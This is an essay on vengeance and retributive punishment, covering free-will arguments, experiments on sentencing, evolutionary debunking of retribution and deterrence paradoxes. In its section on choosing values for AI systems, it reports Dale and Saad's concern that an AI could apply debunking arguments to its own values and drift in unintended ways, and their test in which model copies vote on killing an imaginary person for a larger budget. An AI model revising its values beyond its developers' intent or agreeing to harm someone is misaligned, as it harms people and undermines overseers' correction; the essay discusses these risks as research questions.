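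The philosopher Gregg Caruso reaches much the same conclusion without assuming that every event has a cause. If some of our choices depend on chance events in the brain, we don't control those events either. Caruso also argues that punishment seriously harms people, so anyone who justifies it by desert needs very good grounds for believing in free will, and a disputed theory is not enough. He would treat dangerous offenders like carriers of a deadly disease, whom we may confine to protect others but have no reason to hurt. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) lists him among the philosophers who expect disbelief in free will to do good by leading people to abandon retribution.

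### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists think free will and moral responsibility are possible even if every choice has a cause. In their view, a person deserves blame if he understood what he was doing, acted on his own reasons and was able to respond to reasons against it, even if he didn't create his own character. Mateo knew he was hurting Leah, nobody forced him, and he would have stopped if a director had walked in. For a compatibilist, that can be enough to blame him, whatever neuroscientists discover about his brain. In *On the Potential of Neuroscience*, Blumoff (2005) describes American law as compatibilist because it can accept determinism and still insist that individuals have free will.

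A compatibilist can say that Mr Puppet is as guilty as any other murderer, and that we hesitate to blame him only because the scientists are guilty too. Or she can say that he differs from other murderers because somebody else was using him. The example matters because, according to course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), Greene and Cohen seem to have no other way of showing that people implicitly reject compatibilism.

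Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, cite a study in which people described free will as the ability to make a choice while reasonably free of coercion. Other research they cite found that people excuse someone whose brain another person has manipulated mainly when they think the manipulation bypassed his ability to choose. So people may hesitate over Mr Puppet because they imagine the scientists choosing for him, not because his choices had causes.

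Leah's belief that Mateo deserves to suffer rests on a mistake about what kind of being he is if Greene and Cohen are right, but if the compatibilists are right, she could learn everything about his brain and still keep that belief. Greene and Cohen's argument applies directly only to the belief, not to a bare wish to see him hurt. The philosopher P. F. Strawson denied that resentment depends on a theory of free will.

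### Sentencing a killer who is no longer dangerous

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, tested the psychological part of the argument in four studies. In the first, 244 Americans answered questions about free will and rated how important retribution and benefits to society should each be in criminal punishment. People whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger rated retribution 0.24 standard deviations higher, but their belief had almost no connection with their ratings of social benefits. This fits the claim that only retribution depends on free will. But social conservatism predicted support for retribution more strongly than belief in free will did, and a survey can't show that either one causes that support.

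The second study was an experiment with 46 students. Half read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that rejects free will and explains human behaviour mechanically. The others read a passage from the same book on a different subject. All the students then chose a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. He would first have two years of treatment that nearly always works. The prosecution and the defence agreed that he would not reoffend afterwards and that holding him any longer would deter nobody. If the students believed the story, any further time in prison would be retribution.

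The students chose from seven options, in which 1 meant no prison after the treatment, 2 two years, 3 five years, 4 ten years and 7 life without parole. Those who had read the passage against free will averaged 2.91, and the others 3.96. Shariff and colleagues translate this into about five years against about ten, so doubt about free will seemed to halve the sentence. But the students who had read that passage still imposed about five years on average, even though they could have released the man and imprisoning him further would prevent nothing.

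In the third study, 88 students read popular science articles before sentencing the same killer. One group read about brain-imaging research that separates people's movements from their sense of having intended them, and the other read about nuclear power and headache remedies. None of the articles mentioned free will. The neuroscience readers gave an average sentence of 3.10, against 3.83 for the others, and rated the killer slightly less blameworthy (5.48 against 6.03 out of 7). However, their belief in free will was only a little lower, and the difference could have been due to chance.

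The fourth study compared students at the start and end of a ten-week course. Average sentences fell from 3.41 to 2.91 in a neuroscience class and from 3.32 to 3.08 in a geography class. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops did not differ reliably from each other, so the study provides little evidence that studying neuroscience reduced the sentences. Neuroscience students who thought they had learned more about the brain reduced their sentences more, but those with better grades did not.

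### Weaker belief, similar punishment

Monroe and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger samples and did not find it. In their first study, 1,080 people put either statements against free will or neutral statements about science into their own words. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with "I have free will" averaged 67 in the first group and 83 in the second. Some of these people then learned that one online worker had stolen 80 cents from another, and could take money from the thief. Those who had rewritten the statements against free will did not reliably punish the thief less than the others did.

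The second study suggests why. At a beach in Rhode Island, 275 people read one of six short challenges to free will, a defence of it, or nothing, and then judged someone who had behaved badly. None of the challenges affected how much they blamed him. Whatever they had read, most people were certain he had free will, and 92 per cent were certain he had the capacity to choose. They seem not to have applied the general doubt about free will to the person they were judging.

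In the third study, 191 students watched a video in which a woman took $10 from another person, either by choice or because of a die roll. Statements against free will again reduced the students' belief in it without reliably affecting blame or punishment, but students blamed and punished the woman much more when she had chosen to take the money. People in the secret-punishment experiment had likewise spent more on punishment when a player, rather than a computer, kept everything. So people seem to care about the facts that a compatibilist would ask about.

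Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. On average, arguments against free will reduced belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. Only nine experiments measured punishment. In those, people who had read or heard such arguments punished 0.15 standard deviations less, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish only their successes. The effect disappeared after correction for this, although nine experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable.

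Belief in free will could still influence punishment despite these results. Suppose the link in Shariff's survey is entirely causal, so that reducing belief by one standard deviation reduces support for retribution by 0.24 standard deviations. Reducing belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then reduce that support by 0.24 × 0.29, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Shariff's 46 students showed an effect of 0.82, nearly twelve times as large, so chance probably exaggerated it, or the passage did something besides weaken their belief in free will.

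A reflective person who accepted Caruso's argument would lose far more than 0.29 standard deviations of belief in free will. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026) gives a rough idea of what might follow. Its 8,917 participants rated how much punishment someone deserves for minor wrongs, such as keeping extra change or denting a parked car and driving off. The average rating was 4.33 on a seven-point scale, and ratings rose by 0.11 points for each standard deviation of belief in free will. Someone with the lowest possible belief would be about 3.6 standard deviations below the average. If the relationship were causal and linear, that person would still rate the deserved punishment at about 3.9. This is a long extrapolation from a survey, and people who have reasoned their way to disbelief may differ from people who merely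 tick a low number.

The experiments also gave people little chance to absorb the argument. Genschow and colleagues found that the effect on belief was stronger when people had to summarise or rewrite the material immediately, and weaker by the end of the session. Brandt's procedure would have Leah think repeatedly about the causes of Mateo's behaviour, at moments when she wanted to hurt him.

A few experiments have come closer to her situation. Walton and colleagues cite one by Gill and Cerce in which people heard about an office bully's difficult past. Those who came to think he had less control over the kind of person he became also wanted him punished less. In earlier experiments by Walton and others, undermining belief in free will made people more forgiving and reduced their hatred of wrongdoers. Hatred is closer to vengefulness than a recommended sentence is, and Genschow's analysis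 has no separate result for it. But a story about one man's past may weaken the desire to punish him by arousing pity, and compatibilists can accept that a terrible childhood sometimes leaves a person less able to control himself.

### Judges and a gene for violence

Judges, whose job includes deciding what offenders deserve, may also respond to a biological explanation. In 2012, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery gave 181 American trial judges a fictional case of aggravated battery. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes the case in detail. Every judge read a psychiatrist's testimony that the offender was a psychopath. Half of them also read that his psychopathy was related to a low-activity version of the MAOA gene, which affects how the brain breaks down certain chemical messengers. The testimony was presented by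 the defence for some judges and by the prosecution for others.

The judges treated psychopathy as a reason for a longer sentence, but those who read about the gene gave an average of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 for the others. The diagnosis was the same in both groups, so the genetic explanation seems to have shortened the sentence by about a year.

A biological explanation can reduce a sentence by making the offender seem less to blame, and increase it by making him seem more dangerous. Suppose a judge would give a man nine years because she thinks he deserves them, and four more to protect the public. After hearing a genetic explanation for his crime, she thinks he deserves only seven, but she wants six to protect the public because a genetic cause sounds permanent. The total is still 13 years, so the sentence doesn't reveal that her wish for retribution has weakened.

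When researchers repeated the experiment in Germany, judges who read about the gene considered the offender less legally responsible but did not shorten his prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the genetic evidence, 23 per cent of the judges ordered him confined to a psychiatric hospital, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* found that evidence of a brain disorder led members of the public to choose shorter prison terms but longer involuntary hospital stays. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues found no reliable difference in the sentences chosen by 317 German law students.

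Critics of the American experiment object that its instructions ruled out treatment, which may have pushed judges to think about retribution or danger. The experiment also had no group of judges who read about the same crime without a diagnosis of psychopathy.

Even without these problems, the experiment would be a poor test of the free-will argument. If having a cause is enough to excuse a crime, the gene should make no difference, because the offender's psychopathy must have had some cause. A judge who shortened the sentence by a year because of the gene probably thought it made the offender less able to control himself than other people. That is a compatibilist's reason for leniency, and it does not apply to offenders in general.

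### When the wish to punish comes first

All of this research assumes that people first decide whether an offender was free and then decide what he deserves. They may also do the reverse. *Free to punish* (Clark, Luguri and colleagues, 2014) argues that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. In one experiment, students who had just heard that a classmate had cheated in an exam expressed a stronger belief in free will than students who had not heard this. In her dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, Clark also found that people attributed more freedom of choice to evil historical figures than to good ones.

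If Leah's wish to see Mateo suffer makes her surer that he acted freely, her certainty doesn't independently support the wish. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre describes the danger that someone who wants to punish will become more convinced of free will without noticing why, then use that conviction to justify punishing too harshly.

Monroe and Ysidron (2019) ran three replications and got mixed results. Reading about bad behaviour did not reliably strengthen people's belief in free will in general, but people did attribute more free will to someone who had behaved immorally than to someone who had done something ordinary. Monroe and Ysidron think this difference comes from the breaking of norms rather than from a desire to punish. When someone does something unusually good, bad or merely strange, such as wearing a ballgown to the supermarket, it is more obvious that they could have chosen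 to do the usual thing.

Clark, Winegard and Shariff replied in *Motivated free will belief* (2019) with 14 new studies of 4,014 people. These supported both effects, and eight included unusual behaviour to test the rival explanation. However, Clark, Shniderman and colleagues had found in *Are morally good actions ever free?* (2018) that people also see more free will in good acts than in neutral ones, which a wish to punish cannot explain. So it seems fairly safe to say that people see wrongdoers as especially free, but less safe to say that the desire to punish is the main reason, or that it changes their view of free will in general.

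Motivated reasoning could also affect the dispute between Greene and Cohen and the compatibilists. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, suggest that people's compatibilist judgements come partly from a wish to preserve moral responsibility. If so, the fact that people blame wrongdoers whose acts had causes is weaker evidence that desert and determinism are compatible. But philosophers can defend compatibilism without appealing to popular opinion. People can also have a motive to doubt free will, for example when they have just cheated, and a motive for believing something doesn't make it false.

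To avoid this distortion, Leah would have to decide how free people are before thinking about who would be blamed as a result. She could ask whether she was free when she snapped at a junior colleague, or when she stayed late to help one, and then apply the same standard to Mateo. If she excuses her own temper because she was tired and grew up in a house full of shouting, she must also consider whether his childhood excuses him. She might conclude that neither of them is to blame, or that both are. If she concludes that both are, her belief that he deserves to suffer would survive.

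Even if she concludes that he was not free, she may still want him to suffer. If her belief in his freedom caused the desire, losing that belief should weaken it. But if she believed in his freedom because she wanted him to suffer, she may go on wanting it and look for another justification, perhaps that the vote will protect future colleagues. Researchers could test this by persuading angry victims that the offender was not to blame and then letting them punish him in secret.

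## Does learning why the desire evolved give a reason to give it up?

Suppose Leah concludes that Mateo was free when he bullied her. She can still ask why she believes that people who freely do wrong deserve to suffer. If people have this belief because it made others afraid to harm their ancestors, the belief may have little to do with what anyone deserves. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief or value loses support once we know its origin.

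### The argument step by step

1. People believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whatever the suffering prevents, because this attitude deterred others from harming their ancestors.
2. The attitude would have deterred others just as well if nobody had ever deserved to suffer.
3. If the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, the believer needs some other support for it.
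4. So unless people have other support for it, they have no good reason to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the third premise with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. You have lost your reason for the belief, but you shouldn't conclude that it is false (one species of baobab is native there). Similarly, even a perfect debunking argument would leave open the possibility that Mateo deserves to suffer.

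The argument would also leave most of Leah's beliefs about him unchallenged. She knows what he wrote to her because she read it, and she has ordinary evidence that he meant to hurt her. It casts doubt only on the step from "he hurt me on purpose" to "he ought to suffer for it".

Not everyone accepts the first premise, which is a claim about prehistory. Wiegman traces payback to contests over territory rather than to deterrence. The argument needs only a small change to fit his theory, because attacking intruders enforces a convention about territory whether or not the intruders deserve it. A more serious challenge is that people may hold some moral beliefs because they have recognised good reasons for them. If so, according to *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017), explaining those beliefs by evolution and culture alone is incomplete, just as it would be for beliefs reached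 by competent mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians can prove that 17 is prime, so learning that counting helped our ancestors to survive doesn't lead anyone to doubt it. Retributivists have to identify a comparable justification for their own beliefs.

### Mackie, Greene and Wiegman

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Retributivism*, thought that nothing justifies "positive retributivism", the principle that a wrong act is in itself a reason to punish. He did accept the rule that we must not punish the innocent, which follows from people's rights. One defence of positive retributivism is that the offender repays a debt to society. Mackie replied that if Jones owes Smith $10, throwing $10 away will hurt Jones just as much as paying Smith, but it won't repay the debt. Another defence is that punishment removes an unfair advantage. Mackie pointed out that by that standard, a businessman who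 wins a $100,000 contract by speeding to a meeting should be fined $100,000, while a $1 fine would be enough for someone who murders a man to rob him of $1.

Mackie rejected every justification he knew of for the retributive principle, then asked why so many people find it compelling. He argued that resentment discourages injuries, so natural selection would favour creatures that feel it, even though they don't feel it for that purpose. People also benefit from resenting injuries on one another's behalf, which turns a private grievance into the conviction that wrongs call for punishment. Mackie concluded that retribution makes sense as a sentiment but not as an objective moral truth.

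Evolution enters this argument only after Mackie has failed to find a good justification for retribution. If he had found one, the evolutionary explanation would have done little to weaken it. *Retributive Justice* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys several justifications that philosophers have offered since. Jean Hampton, for example, argued that a wrongdoer's act falsely implies that his victim is worth less than he is, and that punishing him corrects this. Critics ask why others couldn't correct it by censuring him and affirming the victim's worth, without making him suffer. Even if Hampton is right, her theory does little to help Leah, because a secret vote can't affirm anything to anyone else.

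Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), tries to discredit retributivist theories without examining them one by one. He imagines a friend, Alice, who explains her verdicts on the men she dates by their wit, kindness or self-absorption. After scores of dates, she has liked every man who is at least six foot four and no one shorter. We don't need to assess anybody's wit to tell that she is rationalising. Greene thinks that philosophers who defend retribution are rationalising too, because their theories recommend what anger already inclines people to do.

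Greene then asks where the anger came from. Natural selection could have made people want the benefits of cooperation and work out that punishing cheats helps to secure them, or it could have made people want to punish cheats for its own sake. Greene thinks selection nearly always takes the second, more direct route, as it did with hunger. The resulting desire also makes people punish when no good can come of it. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if feelings with this history matched an independent truth about what people deserve. Kant could have explained the match by supposing that God gave people suitable feelings, but Greene thinks a modern philosopher needs another explanation. In a later book, *Moral tribes*, Greene calls the taste for justice "a useful illusion".

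A retributivist can object that anger is a better guide than Alice's taste for tall men. Height has nothing to do with wit, whereas people's anger depends on whether the harm was deliberate and whether the offender had an excuse, both of which matter to retributivists. But selection could have produced this sensitivity because punishing an accident does less to prevent future attacks. People may therefore be good at directing their anger at deliberate offenders without that anger being evidence that those offenders ought to suffer.

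Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, looks for a flaw specific to retribution. He imagines that Geppetto builds Pinocchio as a slightly scrawny boy and foresees that bullies will pick on him. Geppetto therefore gives him an urge to resist bullies even when he is sure to lose, so that in the long run they will choose easier victims. Pinocchio doesn't know this. Standing up to a bully seems worthwhile to him whatever the result, and he might turn that feeling into a principle. Wiegman argues that once Pinocchio learns what Geppetto did, he should stop treating the feeling as evidence for the principle. The principle is that resistance is valuable regardless of its results, but he has the feeling only because of those results.

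Wiegman thinks that people's feelings about punishment are in the same position. They can be evidence that punishment is valuable apart from its results only if they are connected to that value. The feelings might make punishment valuable, but they exist because they deter, so the value would depend on deterrence after all. The value might produce the feelings, but selection would have produced them anyway. Or something else might produce both, though it is hard to think what that could be.

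The three arguments differ in scope. Mackie doubted that any moral principle is objectively true, and used retribution as a test case. Greene wants to weaken the authority of retributive impulses while still allowing actions to be judged by their consequences. He avoids arguing that punishment should aim at good results because it evolved for its results, since what helps spread genes need not be good in any other way. Wiegman's conclusion is the narrowest, because he allows that Pinocchio may be right to keep following his urge. Geppetto designed it to protect him, and it still does. In later work, Wiegman extends the argument from the claim that punishment is good in itself to the claim that it is right in itself.

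### Compassion evolved too

Greene himself raises a difficulty by asking whether he should feel uneasy about loving his children more than other people's if he does so only because they share his genes. He also asks whether people should stop being kind if they are kind because kindness helped their ancestors spread their genes. He calls this one of the most fundamental moral questions of the age and leaves it unanswered in the essay. Mackie's account raises a similar difficulty. He explained gratitude in the same way as resentment, so someone who gives up resentment because of its origin needs a reason to keep gratitude.

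In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) turns this difficulty into a general objection. Philosophers who use such arguments typically want to discredit a few beliefs and keep the rest. Kahane argues that they can't, because a more sweeping argument of the same kind threatens all our values. Even if they could resist that argument, he thinks debunking would lead us to radically revise what we value, if it worked at all.

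Wiegman replies that his argument doesn't extend to other values in this way. It applies only where people think an action is valuable apart from its consequences, and those consequences explain why they think so. He says other values don't have this structure. Survival, for instance, may be part of a person's flourishing, so a feeling that evolved to promote survival could still be a guide to something good.

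This probably doesn't protect even the belief that pain is bad. Most people think a toothache is bad in itself, apart from the damage to the tooth. But natural selection made us dislike pain because creatures that avoided it suffered less damage. So this belief, too, is about something other than consequences, even though consequences caused it. To keep the belief, Wiegman would need a further claim, perhaps that we know pain is bad simply from feeling it. Nobody knows in that way that Mateo deserves to suffer, because the unpleasantness of being angry with him is a fact about the anger, not about what he deserves.

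That points to a better reason to think retribution is more vulnerable to debunking than compassion. A debunking argument removes only the support that comes from the feeling itself, so beliefs with other support can survive it. Someone who cares about a stranger in pain can point to the pain, and to what the stranger would say about it. The corresponding reason to make Mateo suffer would have to be his past conduct, but whether that conduct is a reason to hurt him is the question in dispute. Compassion isn't immune to debunking, since a sceptic can also ask why a stranger's pain is a reason to help, but it has more support apart from the feeling.

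Retribution also involves harming people on purpose. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, describes a growing challenge to retributive punishment. Like Caruso's argument about free will, it relies on the principle that it is wrong to inflict serious harm intentionally unless the moral case for it is highly credible. If the principle is correct, a debunking argument can matter a great deal even if it only makes retributive beliefs less credible. Suppose it lowers Leah's confidence that bullies deserve to suffer from 95 to 60 per cent. Some philosophers think a person should act on whichever moral view she finds most credible, and by that rule she could vote as before. By the standard Shaw describes, 60 per cent would be much too low to justify sending someone to prison. It might also be too low to justify ruining a colleague's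 project, though that is a smaller harm. Being kind to someone who doesn't deserve it is usually a less serious mistake than harming someone who doesn't deserve it.

This is a reason for Leah not to act on her desire. She could accept the reason completely and still hope the rest of the committee votes to end the funding.

### Norms without a further justification

Another defense of retribution denies that it needs further justification. Justifications have to stop somewhere, and "wrongdoers deserve to suffer" may be one such place. This position takes its name from Nichols's *Brute Retributivism* (2013).

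The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends retribution in a related way. He argues that it fits best with the particular judgements about punishment people already accept, rather than deriving it from deeper principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article illustrates such judgements with a man convicted of rape who then falls ill and can't commit another violent crime. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice, where he would live in comfort and occasionally put on prison clothes for a film crew. The public would see the film and believe he was suffering, so the sentence would deter others as well as real punishment would. Many people still think the sentence would be unjust.

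Their reaction shows that they care about more than deterrence. But a debunker can accept that the reaction is strong and common, because she objects to what caused it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an attitude such as tribalism can be deeply rooted in our evolutionary history and still be a poor moral guide.

Moore replies by imagining that he himself has committed a terrible crime. He hopes that he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome punishment. If that would be the right response to his own crime, he argues, it would be condescending to expect less of other offenders. The example removes one suspicion, since hostility to the offender can't explain a man's wish to be punished himself. But natural selection may have shaped guilt as much as it shaped anger. In Frank's theory, both are commitment devices. If a debunking argument works against anger, it probably works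 against Moore's guilt too.

The claim that retribution needs no further justification has more force against Mackie than against Greene or Wiegman. Mackie objected that nobody could explain why a wrong act calls for suffering, and a defender can reply that nobody can explain why cruelty is bad either. Greene and Wiegman object instead that people would believe in retribution whether or not that belief was true. A defender can avoid this objection by treating the norm as a commitment rather than a belief about a moral fact, but then she can no longer say that someone who doesn't share it is mistaken. If Leah's colleagues think Mateo should keep his funding, they and Leah just have different commitments.

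### Why a desire is harder to debunk

The debunking arguments so far have targeted a belief. Kahane points out that such arguments presuppose objectivism, roughly the view that some moral truths don't depend on our attitudes. If there were no such truths, natural selection couldn't have led our beliefs away from them. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette. Showing that the rules of etiquette arose by accident doesn't debunk them, because different rules would have been correct if people's attitudes had developed differently.

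A bare desire is even harder to debunk. Leah may be wrong if she believes that Mateo deserves to suffer, but if she simply wants him to suffer, she isn't making a claim that could be false. Similarly, learning that people like sugar because it helped their ancestors find ripe fruit doesn't show that cake tastes bad. Some philosophers think that wanting something involves seeing it as good, and if they are right, the argument might apply to desires as well. But on the more common view, Leah could agree with everything Greene and Wiegman wrote and still want Mateo to suffer.

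The argument could still weaken Leah's desire indirectly. If she wants Mateo to suffer only because she thinks he deserves it, as a conscientious judge might, then losing that belief should end the desire. But the wish to punish may come before the belief, as it may with belief in free will. IAI's *Morality is motivated by getting revenge* holds that a "strike-back emotion", which people share with other animals, creates a need to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If so, Leah could lose the belief that justified her desire and still want Mateo to suffer.

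Leah might also notice that the desire no longer serves the purpose for which it evolved, but this need not lead her to give it up. Wiegman describes experiments in which a rat learns that pressing a bar brings a certain food, and presses it less once it has eaten its fill of that food. Anger, he argues, makes retaliation attractive without reference to any result, so telling Leah that her secret vote will deter nobody would not weaken her desire in the way that eating weakens the rat's desire to press the bar. Nor does she have to aim at what natural selection favors. As Greene says, it isn't wrong to use birth control or to love an adopted child, though neither spreads one's genes.

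The missing purpose would matter more to someone who had adopted it as her own. Perhaps Leah has always valued her temper because it stops people from taking advantage of her. When she sees that it can't protect her in a secret vote, she has a practical reason to ignore it there, but that reason doesn't apply when Mateo interrupts her in a meeting.

The remaining possibility is that she stops identifying with the desire. Greene reports that when he understands the roots of his retributive impulses, he is less likely to give them moral authority. He doesn't say that the impulses grow weaker, and they may not. Levy compares moral emotions to colour vision in *The evolution of morality*. If evolution had gone differently, we might see ultraviolet light, as some insects do, but knowing this doesn't make red look less red. Similarly, Levy suggests, knowing that our morality is an accident of evolution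 might not weaken the emotions behind it at all.

If Leah reacts as Greene did and judges, after careful reflection, that she would be better off without the desire, both Railton and Harsanyi would discount it, no matter how strong it remains.

However, the origin of the desire doesn't oblige her to react this way. One person may feel that her desire for revenge has led her to act for somebody else's benefit. Another may be proud of a temper that kept her ancestors from being exploited. Both know the same facts, and neither has made an error in reasoning. Whether vengefulness survives this part of reflection could therefore depend on what else each person cares about.

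### An experiment on learning the desire's origin

Greene's remark about himself comes from someone who was already arguing against retribution. Mackie, Greene and Wiegman argue about what people have reason to believe, and their arguments don't predict how much anyone would punish after hearing them. The experiments on free will are only a partial substitute, because they give people a reason to think the offender couldn't help what he did, while the evolutionary story is about the person who wants to punish him.

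A direct test would begin with a real offence, such as another player stealing money from the participant. Some participants, chosen at random, would then read how vengefulness may have evolved and why it can persist when it serves no purpose. A second group would read an equally long account of how compassion evolved, and a third would read about something unrelated. Every participant could then secretly reduce the thief's payment at no cost to themselves. For comparison, a computer would make some of the decisions to steal, as in the secret-punishment experiment.

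The researchers would also need to ask each participant separately whether the thief deserves to lose money, how much she wants him to, and whether she would rather not have that wish. If the argument works as Wiegman intends, her answer to the first question should change. If Levy is right, her answer to the second might not. The third question would show whether she reacts as Greene did. To find out whether debunking also weakens compassion, the researchers could give everyone a chance to donate to a stranger in need and see whether people who had read about the origin of compassion gave less.

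Such an experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the average one in the free-will experiments.

The text would also need careful wording, because some readers take "natural" to mean "acceptable" and could become more comfortable with revenge after learning how it evolved. Others would guess that the researchers want them to be lenient. One version could therefore describe the origin without comment, and another could add the debunking argument. Brandt's procedure requires much more than a single reading, so some participants should reread the material several times, preferably while thinking about the person who robbed them, and choose again weeks later.

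### Choosing values for AI systems

Anyone who wants to build an AI system around people's idealised preferences has to decide in advance how to handle debunking arguments. Dale and Saad mention retribution only as one example of a value that philosophers have tried to debunk, but their analysis applies to it. They consider several kinds of values that developers might give an AI, including the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Such people might want the AI to take the evolutionary origins of their values into account, or to defer to experts, who might recommend dropping certain values. Either way, debunking arguments would affect what the AI should do, even though its instructions referred only to what people want.

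On this approach, how people respond to the argument can matter more than whether it is sound. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If moral truth is whatever survives a certain process of reflection, and she would drop this belief after learning some fact about evolution, then the fact counts against the belief because of its effect on her. Similarly, if Leah would stop wanting revenge after learning where the desire came from, an AI that followed her informed preferences should not help her take it. If she would still want it, the AI would have to treat the desire as hers, however good Wiegman's argument is.

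An AI might also apply debunking arguments to its own values. Dale and Saad warn that if developers never expose a system to these arguments in training, it could encounter them later and change its values in ways nobody intended. Training it to accept them is also risky. An AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from tribalism might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. This is a practical version of Kahane's objection, since an AI that gave up vengefulness because it evolved might give up compassion for the same reason.

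They therefore recommend that an AI err on the side of changing its values too little in response to these arguments, and that people be able to correct it. They reason that responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well would not fix an AI that was already dangerous. This choice is less comfortable for retribution, because a powerful system that kept people's vengefulness might do irreversible harm.

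Dale and Saad's own proposal partly answers this worry. They would give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. As a test, they suggest telling three copies of the language model GPT-4, one of them a utilitarian, that the belief that premature death is bad has a discreditable evolutionary origin. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone (in fact imaginary) in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, one member who still thinks that death is bad can prevent the killing. One member who rejects retribution could likewise prevent the others from making a wrongdoer suffer, even if they never settled whether he deserved it.

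## Could a calm and fully informed person still choose revenge?

Someone who knows why she wants revenge, and knows that it will bring her no lasting relief, could still decide to keep the desire. She might think it useful to be a person who retaliates, or think that wanting a wrongdoer to suffer is the right response to what he did. Philosophers have explored both reasons, and much of their work on the first concerns nuclear weapons.

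### Threats that a good person cannot make

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation whose leaders can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to strike back. They have to mean the threat, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, striking back would be wrong, because it would kill millions of civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

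Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions. It can be right for leaders to intend something that would be wrong to do, because the intention prevents a disaster and they will probably never have to act on it. But a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention, since she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. So it can be right for her to corrupt herself, for instance through a re-education programme that leaves her caring more about retribution than innocent lives.

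Kavka describes an agent who wants to punish serious wrongs "no matter what the cost to others" and who can therefore sincerely intend to retaliate, which is useful as a deterrent, without first having to change himself. He adds that someone already corrupt enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming himself, because his threat would lapse. A vengeful person could learn all this, think it over calmly and conclude that she ought to stay vengeful.

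Kavka's argument covers only cases where a catastrophe is at stake and bluffing would probably fail, and he expects such cases to be rare. But a similar argument from self-interest applies to ordinary life. In the trust game, a player with a visibly vengeful temper did better because the other player was afraid to cheat her. If she could choose her temper in advance, she would have reason to choose a visibly vengeful one.

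### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

In a 1984 essay on deterrence, David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Otherwise, he thought, a rational person would foresee that she would back down, and so could not sincerely intend to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes this as a challenge to the central dogma that it is always rational to do what best serves one's preferences.

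Ten years later, Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, partly withdrew the claim. In one of his examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One decides to stop helping, since his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lane is worth 10 to her if they both maintain it, 6 if she maintains it alone, and 0 if it is ruined. If the threat has a 90 per cent chance of working, its expected value to her is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than the 6 she would get by maintaining the lane alone.

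Suppose he ignores the threat. On Gauthier's earlier view, she should let the lane fall into ruin, because the threat was a good bet when she made it. On Gauthier's later view, she should consider what she has learned since. Carrying out the threat would leave her with 0, whereas she would have had 6 if she had never made it, so she has no good reason to carry it out.

However, Gauthier still allowed retaliation as part of a general policy that leaves her better off than having no policy. If she makes ten such threats over the years and nine succeed, she has 90 in total even after carrying out the tenth, compared with 60 if she had never threatened anyone. Gauthier excluded only what he called apocalyptic threats, such as a suicidal nuclear strike, where carrying out a single one would lose her more than the whole policy could gain.

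Leah's temper could be a policy of this kind. If it has protected her for years, Gauthier's later view might allow her to act on it even when she loses something by doing so. But he compares having a policy only with having none. Leah might do better with a policy of retaliating only when someone could find out, and that policy would not cover her secret vote. A defender of her temper could reply that people who know her well would sense that she wouldn't retaliate in secret. Mateo might have treated her better if he had expected her to hurt him even in a secret ballot.

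### Parfit's robber

In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis (1984) denies that an action must be rational because it was rational to intend it. He treats whether to form an intention and whether to act on it as separate questions, so answering one does not settle the other.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example of what he calls "rational irrationality". A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Even if he does, the robber may well kill the whole family to stop them describing his car to the police. So the man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. When the robber threatens the children, the man says that he loves them and so asks the robber to kill them. Because threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

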